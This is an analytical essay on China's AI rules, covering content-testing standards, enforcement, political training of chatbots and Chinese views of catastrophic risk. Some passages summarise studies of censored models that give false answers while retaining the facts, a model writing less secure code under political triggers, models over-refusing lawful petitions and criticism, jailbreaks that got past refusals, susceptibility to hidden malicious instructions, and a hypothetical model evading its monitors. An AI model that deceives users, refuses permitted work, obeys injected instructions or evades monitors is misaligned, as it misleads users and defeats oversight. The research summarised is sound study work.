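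The standard lists twice as many rights risks as political risks, but it requires more work on each political risk. It requires at least 200 keywords for each political risk, at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, and none for the commercial or personal-rights risks.

The minimum questions in the table add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the subjects of at least 870 more. The chatbot passes or fails on its overall score. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one risk, a chatbot could answer all 50 badly, lose only about 2.5 percentage points, and stay well above the 90% threshold if it does well on the rest. An official who cared intensely about one danger would probably have set a separate pass mark for it.

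The standard also covers technical security. Companies must audit their code for vulnerabilities, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), watch for attacks through users' inputs, and keep training systems separate from those that serve the public. Assessors check these duties mostly by examining plans and logs, whereas they use a numerical test to measure what the chatbot says about Taiwan.

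The list also has no entry for a model's ability to escape human control or help someone make a pathogen, though the terrorism and national security entries might cover some misuse. China deals with those dangers mainly through voluntary frameworks.

### Control when strong, growth when behind

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese policy swings between growth and control depending on how Beijing sees its own position. Leaders regulate technology lightly, as a source of growth, when they think China is technologically weak, and tighten control when they feel strong.

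From 2017 to early 2020, the government invested heavily in AI and imposed few rules. In the next period, Chinese firms led the world market in facial recognition, and many in the Party believed the country had caught up with or overtaken the United States. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, so leaders also felt it could withstand a crackdown on technology companies. The CAC wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media in these years.

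OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. China's economy grew only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% by June 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had issued a harsh draft in April that still reflected the earlier mood, but the final rules in July were softer, in response to these pressures. The National Development and Reform Commission signed the final version directly after the CAC, ahead of five other agencies, and in China the order of signatures is a sign of influence. China also put off its plans for a general AI law.

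In the earlier formula, ChatGPT raised the race cost of strict content rules, and the CAC responded by relaxing them. Singer and Sheehan offer another possible reason. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip about Tiananmen does less damage than a social media post that millions of people share. If officials came to believe this, they relaxed the rules because they expected less harm from chatbots, and would have done so even without an American lead.

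The release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model nearly as capable as the best American ones, ended this period in early 2025. It restored Beijing's confidence in its technology, but the economy stayed weak. In the first quarter of 2025, investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half from a year earlier. Until then, technological confidence and economic growth had risen and fallen together. This made policy easier to predict, but it also makes it impossible to tell which of the two was driving policy.

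Since then the government has both tightened and loosened its control over AI. It introduced the labelling and companion rules, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. It also sped up filings and encouraged businesses to use agents. The theory explains the retreat of 2023 well, but three earlier periods are too few to establish what it predicts when the government is confident but the economy is weak.

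### Fear for jobs, and fear of the fear

A newer motive is concern about AI's effect on jobs. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. The effect on jobs came sixth in 2024 and second in 2026, almost level with misinformation. Only about a dozen people took part, and Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, but official documents changed in the same direction.

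Several participants in Chinese policymaking independently told Sheehan that events in Wuhan had changed officials' minds. Baidu was introducing driverless taxis there in 2024. A local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and a couple of weeks later a Baidu taxi hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt. The argument about jobs became one of the most popular topics on Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking its cars and cancelling at the last minute, but could find no record of this. If it happened, it would help explain why a brief quarrel had so much influence, because the Party watches closely for workers acting together.

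In 2025 the "AI+" plan, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, called for assessments of AI's risks to jobs. A national standard soon explained how to conduct these assessments, but they are not compulsory. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and jobs, but two months later Sheehan had seen nothing concrete. The researcher who wrote an earlier article in Study Times, a newspaper for Party cadres, called AI's impact on jobs "real and substantial" and warned that office workers would lose jobs too, according to Geopolitechs.

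Courts and arbitrators have gone further than the ministries. An arbitrator in Beijing decided that a company broke labour law when it dismissed someone because AI could do the job. The company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not call the change an outside event that ended the contract. In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou ruled similarly in the case of a quality assurance supervisor whose employer had automated the role, according to The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights*. But the decisions may not deter many employers. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* points out that at worst a company has to pay the severance it already owed.

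The government is worried about public alarm as well as unemployment. An official newspaper wrote in 2026 that anxiety about technology, like AI itself, must be "controllable", and told platforms to stop promoting claims that people who don't use AI will fall behind. Unemployment is also a matter of regime control, because it could threaten the Party's hold on power even if nobody says anything forbidden. But preventing it is harder than censoring speech. Filtering a chatbot's answers burdens one industry, while discouraging layoffs would slow the spread of AI through the whole economy, which the AI+ plan is meant to accelerate. Sheehan suspects that the authorities want to slow it somewhat to give themselves more time.

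### Are the rules enforced?

The number of filings has grown quickly. The CAC had accepted 64 generative AI services by the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. Companies completed another 446 filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Adding the 72 filings and 49 registrations in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* to the February totals gives 868 filings by the end of April 2026, plus 530 registered apps and functions that used models already on file. These totals include only accepted filings, so we can't tell from them how often officials refused a service or made a company change it.

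Penalties are a better measure of pressure. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal content, Merits & Tree report. That is about ten times as many products as had filed or registered by April. Some may not have needed to file or register, but the gap suggests that a large part of the market had been operating outside the system.

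The CAC has also sanctioned well-known products for labelling violations. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports sanctions against the video editor Jianying and the media generator Jimeng AI, both owned by ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies. By May 2026 the CAC had widened its enforcement of labelling, according to Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026).

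The fines are small relative to the size of the companies. Under the companion rules, a provider that refuses to correct a serious violation faces a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. The power to stop a service matters much more. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

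ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both withdrew their customised agents on 15 July 2026, the day these rules took effect, although some users objected to losing a long-standing companion. The timing strongly suggests regulation was a cause. But Doubao called the withdrawal a "product adjustment", and an industry observer in Ma and Zhang (2026), *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, thought the companies also wanted to spend less on services with limited commercial prospects.

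Other duties have gone mostly unenforced. Singer and Sheehan consider the demand to spread "positive energy" too vague to enforce. Regulators first required labels for AI-generated content in the recommendation rules, but Sheehan writes that nobody really enforced this, and regulators didn't settle the details until 2025. Chinese regulators often start with a general rule and make it more precise over several years, so they may later enforce a more precise version of a rule they don't enforce now. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the national standard, doubts whether China can enforce the standard's stricter parts while companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

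The largest gap in the rules is deliberate. The generative AI and companion rules apply to services offered to the public in China. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the companion rules to exclude systems for internal use or research, and the generative AI rules have the same limit. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without filing it or running any test questions on it. This exemption makes much more sense if the main concern is what the public reads than if it is an accident inside the laboratory.

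### Applying the four tests

China adopted these rules without a treaty, largely in response to domestic developments: personalised news feeds, face-swapping apps and the popularity of AI companions. Foreign influence came mostly through competition. Beijing softened its rules on generative AI because of ChatGPT, without any foreign government asking it to. Self-interest therefore explains the rules well on the first test.

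The rules also burden developers, who have to filter their data, write and update thousands of questions, pay monitors and wait about two months for approval in Beijing. Doubao and Qwen gave up a feature that some users valued. But officials have tried to limit the burden by helping companies comply, and have avoided measures that would seriously slow the industry. China doesn't yet have compulsory job assessments, which would show that officials are willing to burden the industry more.

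The evidence on enforcement is strong for political content and increasingly strong for labels. It is too early to judge the companion rules, which had been in force for less than five months in early December 2026. Protection against dismissal looks weak. Outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly the CAC examines a company's technical security work.

China kept adding AI rules after the United States relaxed its own. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. China adopted its labelling rules two months later and added rules on AI companions in 2026. But the American order had never required chatbots to be registered or tested for political content, so only Chinese companies had ever faced those requirements. The American lead in AI put more pressure on China's rules than American deregulation did. After ChatGPT appeared, Beijing dropped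 its demand that companies guarantee the truth of whatever their models produced, but kept compulsory filing and the ban on subversive content.

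## Does political control of AI make it safer?

The Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling what chatbots say about politics, so it may also want to control what more powerful systems can do. If so, people outside China would benefit from the Party's fear of losing power, as they probably did when it kept nuclear warheads away from the officers who would fire them.

### Why the Party might fear AI that it can't correct

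In *Red Lines*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) writes that China's party-state "does not tolerate independent power centers". An AI system that officials could no longer correct or shut down would be such a centre. China's rulers would lose power along with everyone else, so they have a personal reason to prevent this that they don't have for every industrial accident.

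Remler instead argues that the Party's eagerness to spread advanced AI at home and abroad shows how robust its controls are. If China's leaders also believe the controls are robust, the fear of losing control will not make them cautious. A leadership that has purged most of its top generals may even trust machines more than human officers, and so rely more on AI.

Censorship has also given China tools that could reduce other dangers. The registry shows officials who offers which model to the public. They could add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks to the existing pre-release tests for chatbots. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for a nerve agent in much the same way as they train it to refuse requests for a protest leaflet. Officials could also use their power to withdraw a service, whatever the problem with it.

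Chinese officials also have practice using these tools. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that he had expected the CAC to interfere less after it softened its rules on generative AI. Entrepreneurs he met in Shanghai convinced him that it was still constantly testing models, and that the content it would accept changed by the day or week.

But these tests measure what a model says, and many of the worst failures would come from its actions. A list of questions can show whether a chatbot criticises Xi Jinping, but not whether an AI agent will delete a company's files, copy itself to another computer or conceal a mistake. To find that out, testers have to let the agent act and watch it, which takes different tests and experts.

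### Obedience and safety

People who disagree about political control of AI often use "safe" to mean three different things. They may mean that a model obeys its operator, the company or ministry that runs it, or that it doesn't deceive or injure its users. They may also mean that it doesn't harm outsiders, who neither run it nor use it. These include foreigners and citizens whose own state uses the model to watch or punish them.

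| System | Does it obey its operator? | Is it safe for its users? | Is it safe for outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that gives false answers about Tiananmen, as its developer intended | Yes | No | Mostly |
| A program that reliably finds protest organisers for the police | Yes | Yes | No |
| An assistant that helps anyone plan a cyberattack | Only if the operator allows this | Yes | No |
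| An office assistant that follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email | No | No | It depends on the instructions |

Political training aims at obedience. The case for political control therefore depends on whether obedience also brings the other two kinds of safety.

### How a model learns a political line

Developers can shape a model's politics before, during and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. Ball and Hackemann (2026) describe the main methods in *Position*.

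A developer can start by filtering the model's initial training text, using lists of banned words or a program that recognises unwanted content. The model then can't repeat a fact missing from that text unless someone supplies it later. This is the most thorough method, but also the most expensive.

Propaganda can enter a model's training text without the developer intending it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports an experiment published in Nature. The researchers took Llama 2, an American model that had seen little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. In nearly 80% of comparisons, the retrained model gave a friendlier answer about Beijing than the original. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as democratic.

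In the next stage, called post-training, developers teach the model how to answer. They can reward answers that human raters prefer, or have the model criticise and revise its own drafts using written principles. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the CAC expected companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party.

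Finally, the operator can add hidden instructions or a separate filter when people use the model. This takes little money or expertise. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged it.

A model trained to follow a political line often still retains the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The models often gave false answers but sometimes correct ones. When the researchers asked the models to judge their own answers, the models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. The researchers had picked questions that Qwen answered badly,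 so the study doesn't show how often ordinary users get false answers.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) proposes that a model first detects a sensitive subject, and that its training determines whether it refuses, gives a slanted answer or responds normally. When the researchers removed the internal signal for political sensitivity, most of the models they tested gave accurate answers.

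It is less clear how firmly a model keeps to the political line after someone downloads it. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 with no outside filter. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned the task in detail and then refused, so the refusal must have come from the model itself. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Amazon's hosted copy of R1 gave ordinary answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, while another version of R1 did not.

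*R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tended to make R1 censor itself. V3 censored its answers to about 13% of them, which suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship late in training. However, the researchers ran V3 on Microsoft's cloud, and the Amazon result shows that answers can vary by host.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

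In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each for most models. They took the subjects from social media posts that censors had removed, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

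Regulation is a likely cause of the Chinese models' higher refusal rates. They refused more than the American models in English too, so Chinese-language training text can't explain the whole difference. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. But Pan and Xu stress that they only observed finished models, and that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain why it refused less. Most of the nine models date from 2023.

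Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a better design and newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows the share of English-language requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
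|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The model Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers asked about Chinese cities instead, it declined and recommended official channels.

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people act together. Among requests that supported the government, they refused 24% of those that only expressed an opinion and 54% of those that involved organising others. Protecting the government from criticism wouldn't explain this difference, since all of these requests supported it, but the difference is consistent with a party that worries about any organisation it doesn't run.

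Audits that only count refusals can miss a lot of political control. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models avoided the request without openly refusing in 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* follows one family of models through three generations, as refusals fell to zero and slanted answers rose to the maximum on the researchers' scale. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures slant directly. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when answering in Chinese and 7% when answering in English.

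Some recent Chinese models answer sensitive questions more frankly than their reputation suggests. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes tests in which the AI evaluation company Vals AI asked models hundreds of such questions in several languages. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

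American models have a milder form of the same problem. Osmonbekov reports that the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, tested ten American and Chinese models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi but made all five about Donald Trump. The testers were in Australia, where both flyers are legal.

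### Does political training affect other kinds of safety?

A direct test of whether political control makes AI safer would need two copies of the same model, with only one given political training, and a comparison of how they behave on everything else. None of the studies described here does this, but their indirect evidence suggests some harm and very little benefit.

Political control most clearly harms honesty. When a Qwen model gives users false answers about Tiananmen despite having learned the facts, it does so by design. Casademunt and colleagues also found that training Qwen on honest answers about unrelated subjects made its political answers more truthful, so honesty on one subject seems to affect honesty on others. They did not test whether political training makes a model less honest about, say, its own mistakes, which would matter much more to anyone trying to supervise it.

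CrowdStrike found evidence that political control may make a model's code less secure. It gave DeepSeek-R1 fifty programming tasks and varied irrelevant details about the customer. R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the prompt named no customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek did this deliberately. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected its code.

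That explanation is a guess, and one comparison counts against it. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training an American Llama model on R1's answers, often showed even larger differences in code quality than R1 did. Casademunt and colleagues found that a model of the same name told far fewer political falsehoods than R1. If political training caused both problems, one would expect them to shrink together. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the named client had a similar effect on code from Qwen3-Coder. A company that publishes its own modified version of the model made those measurements, and nobody outside the company had repeated them by 1 November.

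A model can follow the Party line and still be easy for an attacker to control. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) summarises a test by CAISI, the American government's AI standards centre, in which DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from its user's task. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American models. The test doesn't show that one weakness caused the other, since DeepSeek may have spent less on security. In 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, seemed better at resisting such attacks than other Chinese open models, but blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

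A model's refusal of harmful requests also doesn't seem to depend on its political refusals. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed a Qwen model's political refusals by adjusting its internal activity, and the model still refused harmful requests. A developer could presumably do the opposite and build a model that never criticises the Chinese Communist Party but helps with almost anything else.

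Pushing a model towards a political position may also produce behaviour that nobody asked for, as an American case shows. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk's company changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok to bring it closer to his views. One new instruction told it to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok then praised Hitler and produced antisemitic answers. This was an instruction rather than training, and it came from a company owner rather than a government.

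### The information problem of autocracy

Rulers can only prevent a failure if they hear about the danger in time. In an autocracy, subordinates often hide bad news because their careers depend on pleasing their superiors. No free press or opposition party can expose what they hide, so the rulers learn of failures late. Engineers knew about the RBMK reactor's faulty control rods before the Chernobyl disaster, but nobody repaired them. After the Wenzhou train crash, however, photographs spread online despite the censors.

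Political scientists have long argued that clever autocrats allow some criticism. Liu and colleagues review this work, including studies of Chinese social media by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. Those studies found that censors often left even harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people organise. Leaders in Beijing can use complaints about a corrupt mayor, but they are threatened by a call to gather outside the mayor's office.

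Chatbots distinguish less carefully between criticism and organising. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 42% of requests that criticised the government but involved no organising, even though three of the four correctly labelled 95% of such criticism as involving no organising when asked to classify it. Liu and colleagues can't determine why the models refuse so much, but the developers' incentives may be one reason. A company may be punished for an answer its chatbot should have refused, but rarely for an unnecessary refusal.

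Liu and colleagues conclude that such a filter deprives rulers of useful information. They may overstate the loss, since the company still has a record of what the user asked, which officials could learn from. A refusal mostly hurts the citizen who wanted help with a complaint.

AI might also reduce the information problem. Remler writes that AI surveillance makes it possible to control 1.4 billion people on a scale that no human bureaucracy could match. Leaders could use similar tools to check what provincial officials tell them. But the tools need honest data. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have removed subjects such as protests from much of the Chinese text that models are trained on, and the Llama experiment shows how easily a model absorbs state media. A leader who asks such a model whether a policy is working may get an answer that repeats his own propaganda. The government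 could keep an uncensored model for its own use, but that model would still lack information that was never recorded.

The information problem weakens the argument that the Party will be careful with AI because it fears losing control. Suppose an engineer at a favoured Chinese laboratory finds that a new model evades its monitors. The engineer must tell a manager who has promised results, and the manager must tell an official who has promoted the company. The public has seen nothing, so it cannot expose the problem. The Party may have a stronger motive than an elected government to act on the warning, but it may also be less likely to receive it. Companies in democracies also hide embarrassing results and may keep a laboratory failure secret, but journalists, courts and political opponents make that harder to do for long.

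### When the state is the danger

The most fundamental objection is that political control protects the Party at other people's expense. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, argues that key parts of Beijing's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Its evidence includes sample test questions partly written by a body that helped draft China's national standard. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism. When the group asked three Chinese chatbots in English about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two named none and praised the government's work instead.

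The China Media Project was responding to Western researchers, including Sheehan, who thought Chinese and foreign ideas of safety were converging. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Party documents long used it mainly for political stability. Sheehan told Colville in 2024 that some documents had also begun to use it for large-scale accidents and catastrophic risks. Chinese work on AI safety can address both political stability and these other risks. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the standard that tests chatbots for political content.

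Remler goes further and argues that the most significant risks come from the political system that builds and uses Chinese AI. He describes China's AI rules as an instrument of political control and warns that the Party can use AI for censorship, surveillance, espionage and war. His report is about threats to American security, and he mostly leaves risks such as uncontrolled AI to other research, so it doesn't refute the claim that the Party would try to prevent a loss of control. The Party could prevent one and still use AI against its own citizens and other countries.

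A perfectly obedient model would make repression easier. Repression has always needed many people to read letters, follow suspects and make arrests, and some of them hesitate, take bribes or warn their neighbours. A model that reliably follows orders would not hesitate, take bribes or warn anyone. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "dual-use" because each improvement also helps a government that wants to suppress information. They still oppose ending alignment research, since poorly aligned models can injure users and help criminals.

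They also discuss the view that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, are a kind of "freedom insurance" for people under censorship. Jailbreaks seem to work for now. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues rewrote requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging elections or suppressing opponents, that Chinese models had refused in English. The models then helped in 74.5% of cases. The weakness that lets dissidents get round censorship can therefore also let officials, or anyone else, get round restrictions that protect dissidents.

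## How seriously does China take catastrophic AI risks?

The tests that public chatbots must pass in China don't check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into a power grid or escape human control. Specialists call these dangers catastrophic AI risks. Chinese leaders have talked about them more often since 2024, and some of the country's best-known scientists have warned of human extinction. Warnings are easy to issue, so what Chinese developers test, publish and release is better evidence of how seriously the country takes these risks.

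### What the leadership has said

In 2021 an advisory body to China's science ministry called on developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that policymakers saw risks in powerful future systems but cared more at the time about online content.

The Party's leaders adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years. They placed this goal among public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which AI risks they meant. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the *People's Daily*, also called for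 research on "frontier safety technology".

Two months later TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), partly to "promote consensus and coordinated efforts" among governments, companies and researchers. The committee revised it in September 2025. SESEC, a European standards office in China, reports in its notice *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version classifies risks more finely and introduces principles for grading them. It also adds a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calling this a "major leap". In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

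The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, held a study session on AI in April 2025, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". China's national emergency plan, revised that February, already mentioned AI safety alongside older dangers. TC260 later issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but they refer only briefly to the risks of frontier models, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and follows Chinese policy closely.

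In late 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the risk that AI could help people misuse chemicals. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention AI. Concordia AI suggests that officials may have singled out chemicals to advertise China's leadership of an international workshop on AI and chemical safety.

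Xi Jinping spoke about AI and "loss of control" in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, calls this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI. He had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from secondary ones, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves. But according to the commentary, China's leaders probably don't have in mind the alignment failures that concern safety researchers abroad.

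In September 2026, China's AI regulator warned about loss of control and AI's use in biology, and TC260 issued a third version of its framework, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. TC260 had also published the first two versions in September, so the third may not have been a diplomatic gesture, even though it came shortly before Xi was due to meet Donald Trump.

None of these texts gives developers a legal duty to prevent a catastrophe. A plenum decision or Politburo session sets priorities for officials, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that TC260's framework is not binding, though it may preview future standards or regulations. The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding, but it adds no new duties for AI developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC was in no hurry to issue further binding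 rules after those on generative AI, because it could keep its influence by updating the framework every year.

### The experts who raised the alarm

A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic AI risks in the late 2010s. The best known is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people. If we do nothing, he said, "we are going to be eliminated". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a similar warning that Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave to the UN Security Council. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, collected the most encouraging Chinese statements it could find,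 so its list is a poor guide to average opinion.

Foreign contacts gave these scientists more influence at home. Several signed an international statement on extinction risk in May 2023. That November, the British government invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese documents, found that the summit made some of China's leading AI thinkers want a Chinese institute. After the plenum, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete to become the national institute, and some set up websites claiming that title.

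The government did not choose among the competing institutions. In February 2025, on the sidelines of another summit in Paris, they appeared together as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interest in growth.

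CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions with foreigners. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

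An NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government supports the association, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Singer and colleagues think this support comes mainly from wanting to join global discussions. They also see a domestic reason for concern, because since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, a serious accident could start in a Chinese laboratory. The government would find it harder to shield the Chinese public from the effects of such an accident than from those of a foreign product it already blocks.

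The association has also brought the subject to Chinese audiences. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports. By 2026 one of the association's leaders, Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had become chair of an expert group whose vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and other state bodies. Working with security officials gives him a better chance of turning warnings into standards than giving speeches abroad would. At the group's first meeting in March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

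### A Chinese framework with red lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese plan for managing catastrophic AI risks. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It uses two thresholds for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning, such as a sign that a model is acquiring a dangerous ability, and the red line marks a risk the framework treats as intolerable.

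A developer whose model stays below the yellow line can release it normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict who can use the model or how. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework. None crossed a red line, though some were in the yellow zone. The tests covered strategic deception and automated AI research, which Chinese evaluators had rarely examined. The laboratory ran them on software that the British institute had developed. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step but says Chinese work on testing, safeguards and alignment is still far less mature than British and American work.

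Concordia AI has kept testing since then. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Chinese law did not require the models' developers to respond. The framework works like the safety policies of American companies, except that the people who wrote it have no power over Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which build some of China's strongest models.

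### What Chinese developers publish and release

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to publish safety policies with concrete risk thresholds. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at the time, and two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined in February 2025. AI Frontiers reviewed the promises later in 2025 and found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept theirs, while companies elsewhere had a mixed record.

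*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, explains that most Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and change it. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Publishing weights spreads Chinese AI quickly, but the developer can't recall them if a danger appears later, and users can retrain the model not to refuse requests. Fu Ying, the former diplomat who announced CnAISDA, concedes that open models may be easier to misuse but argues that outsiders can find their faults more easily.

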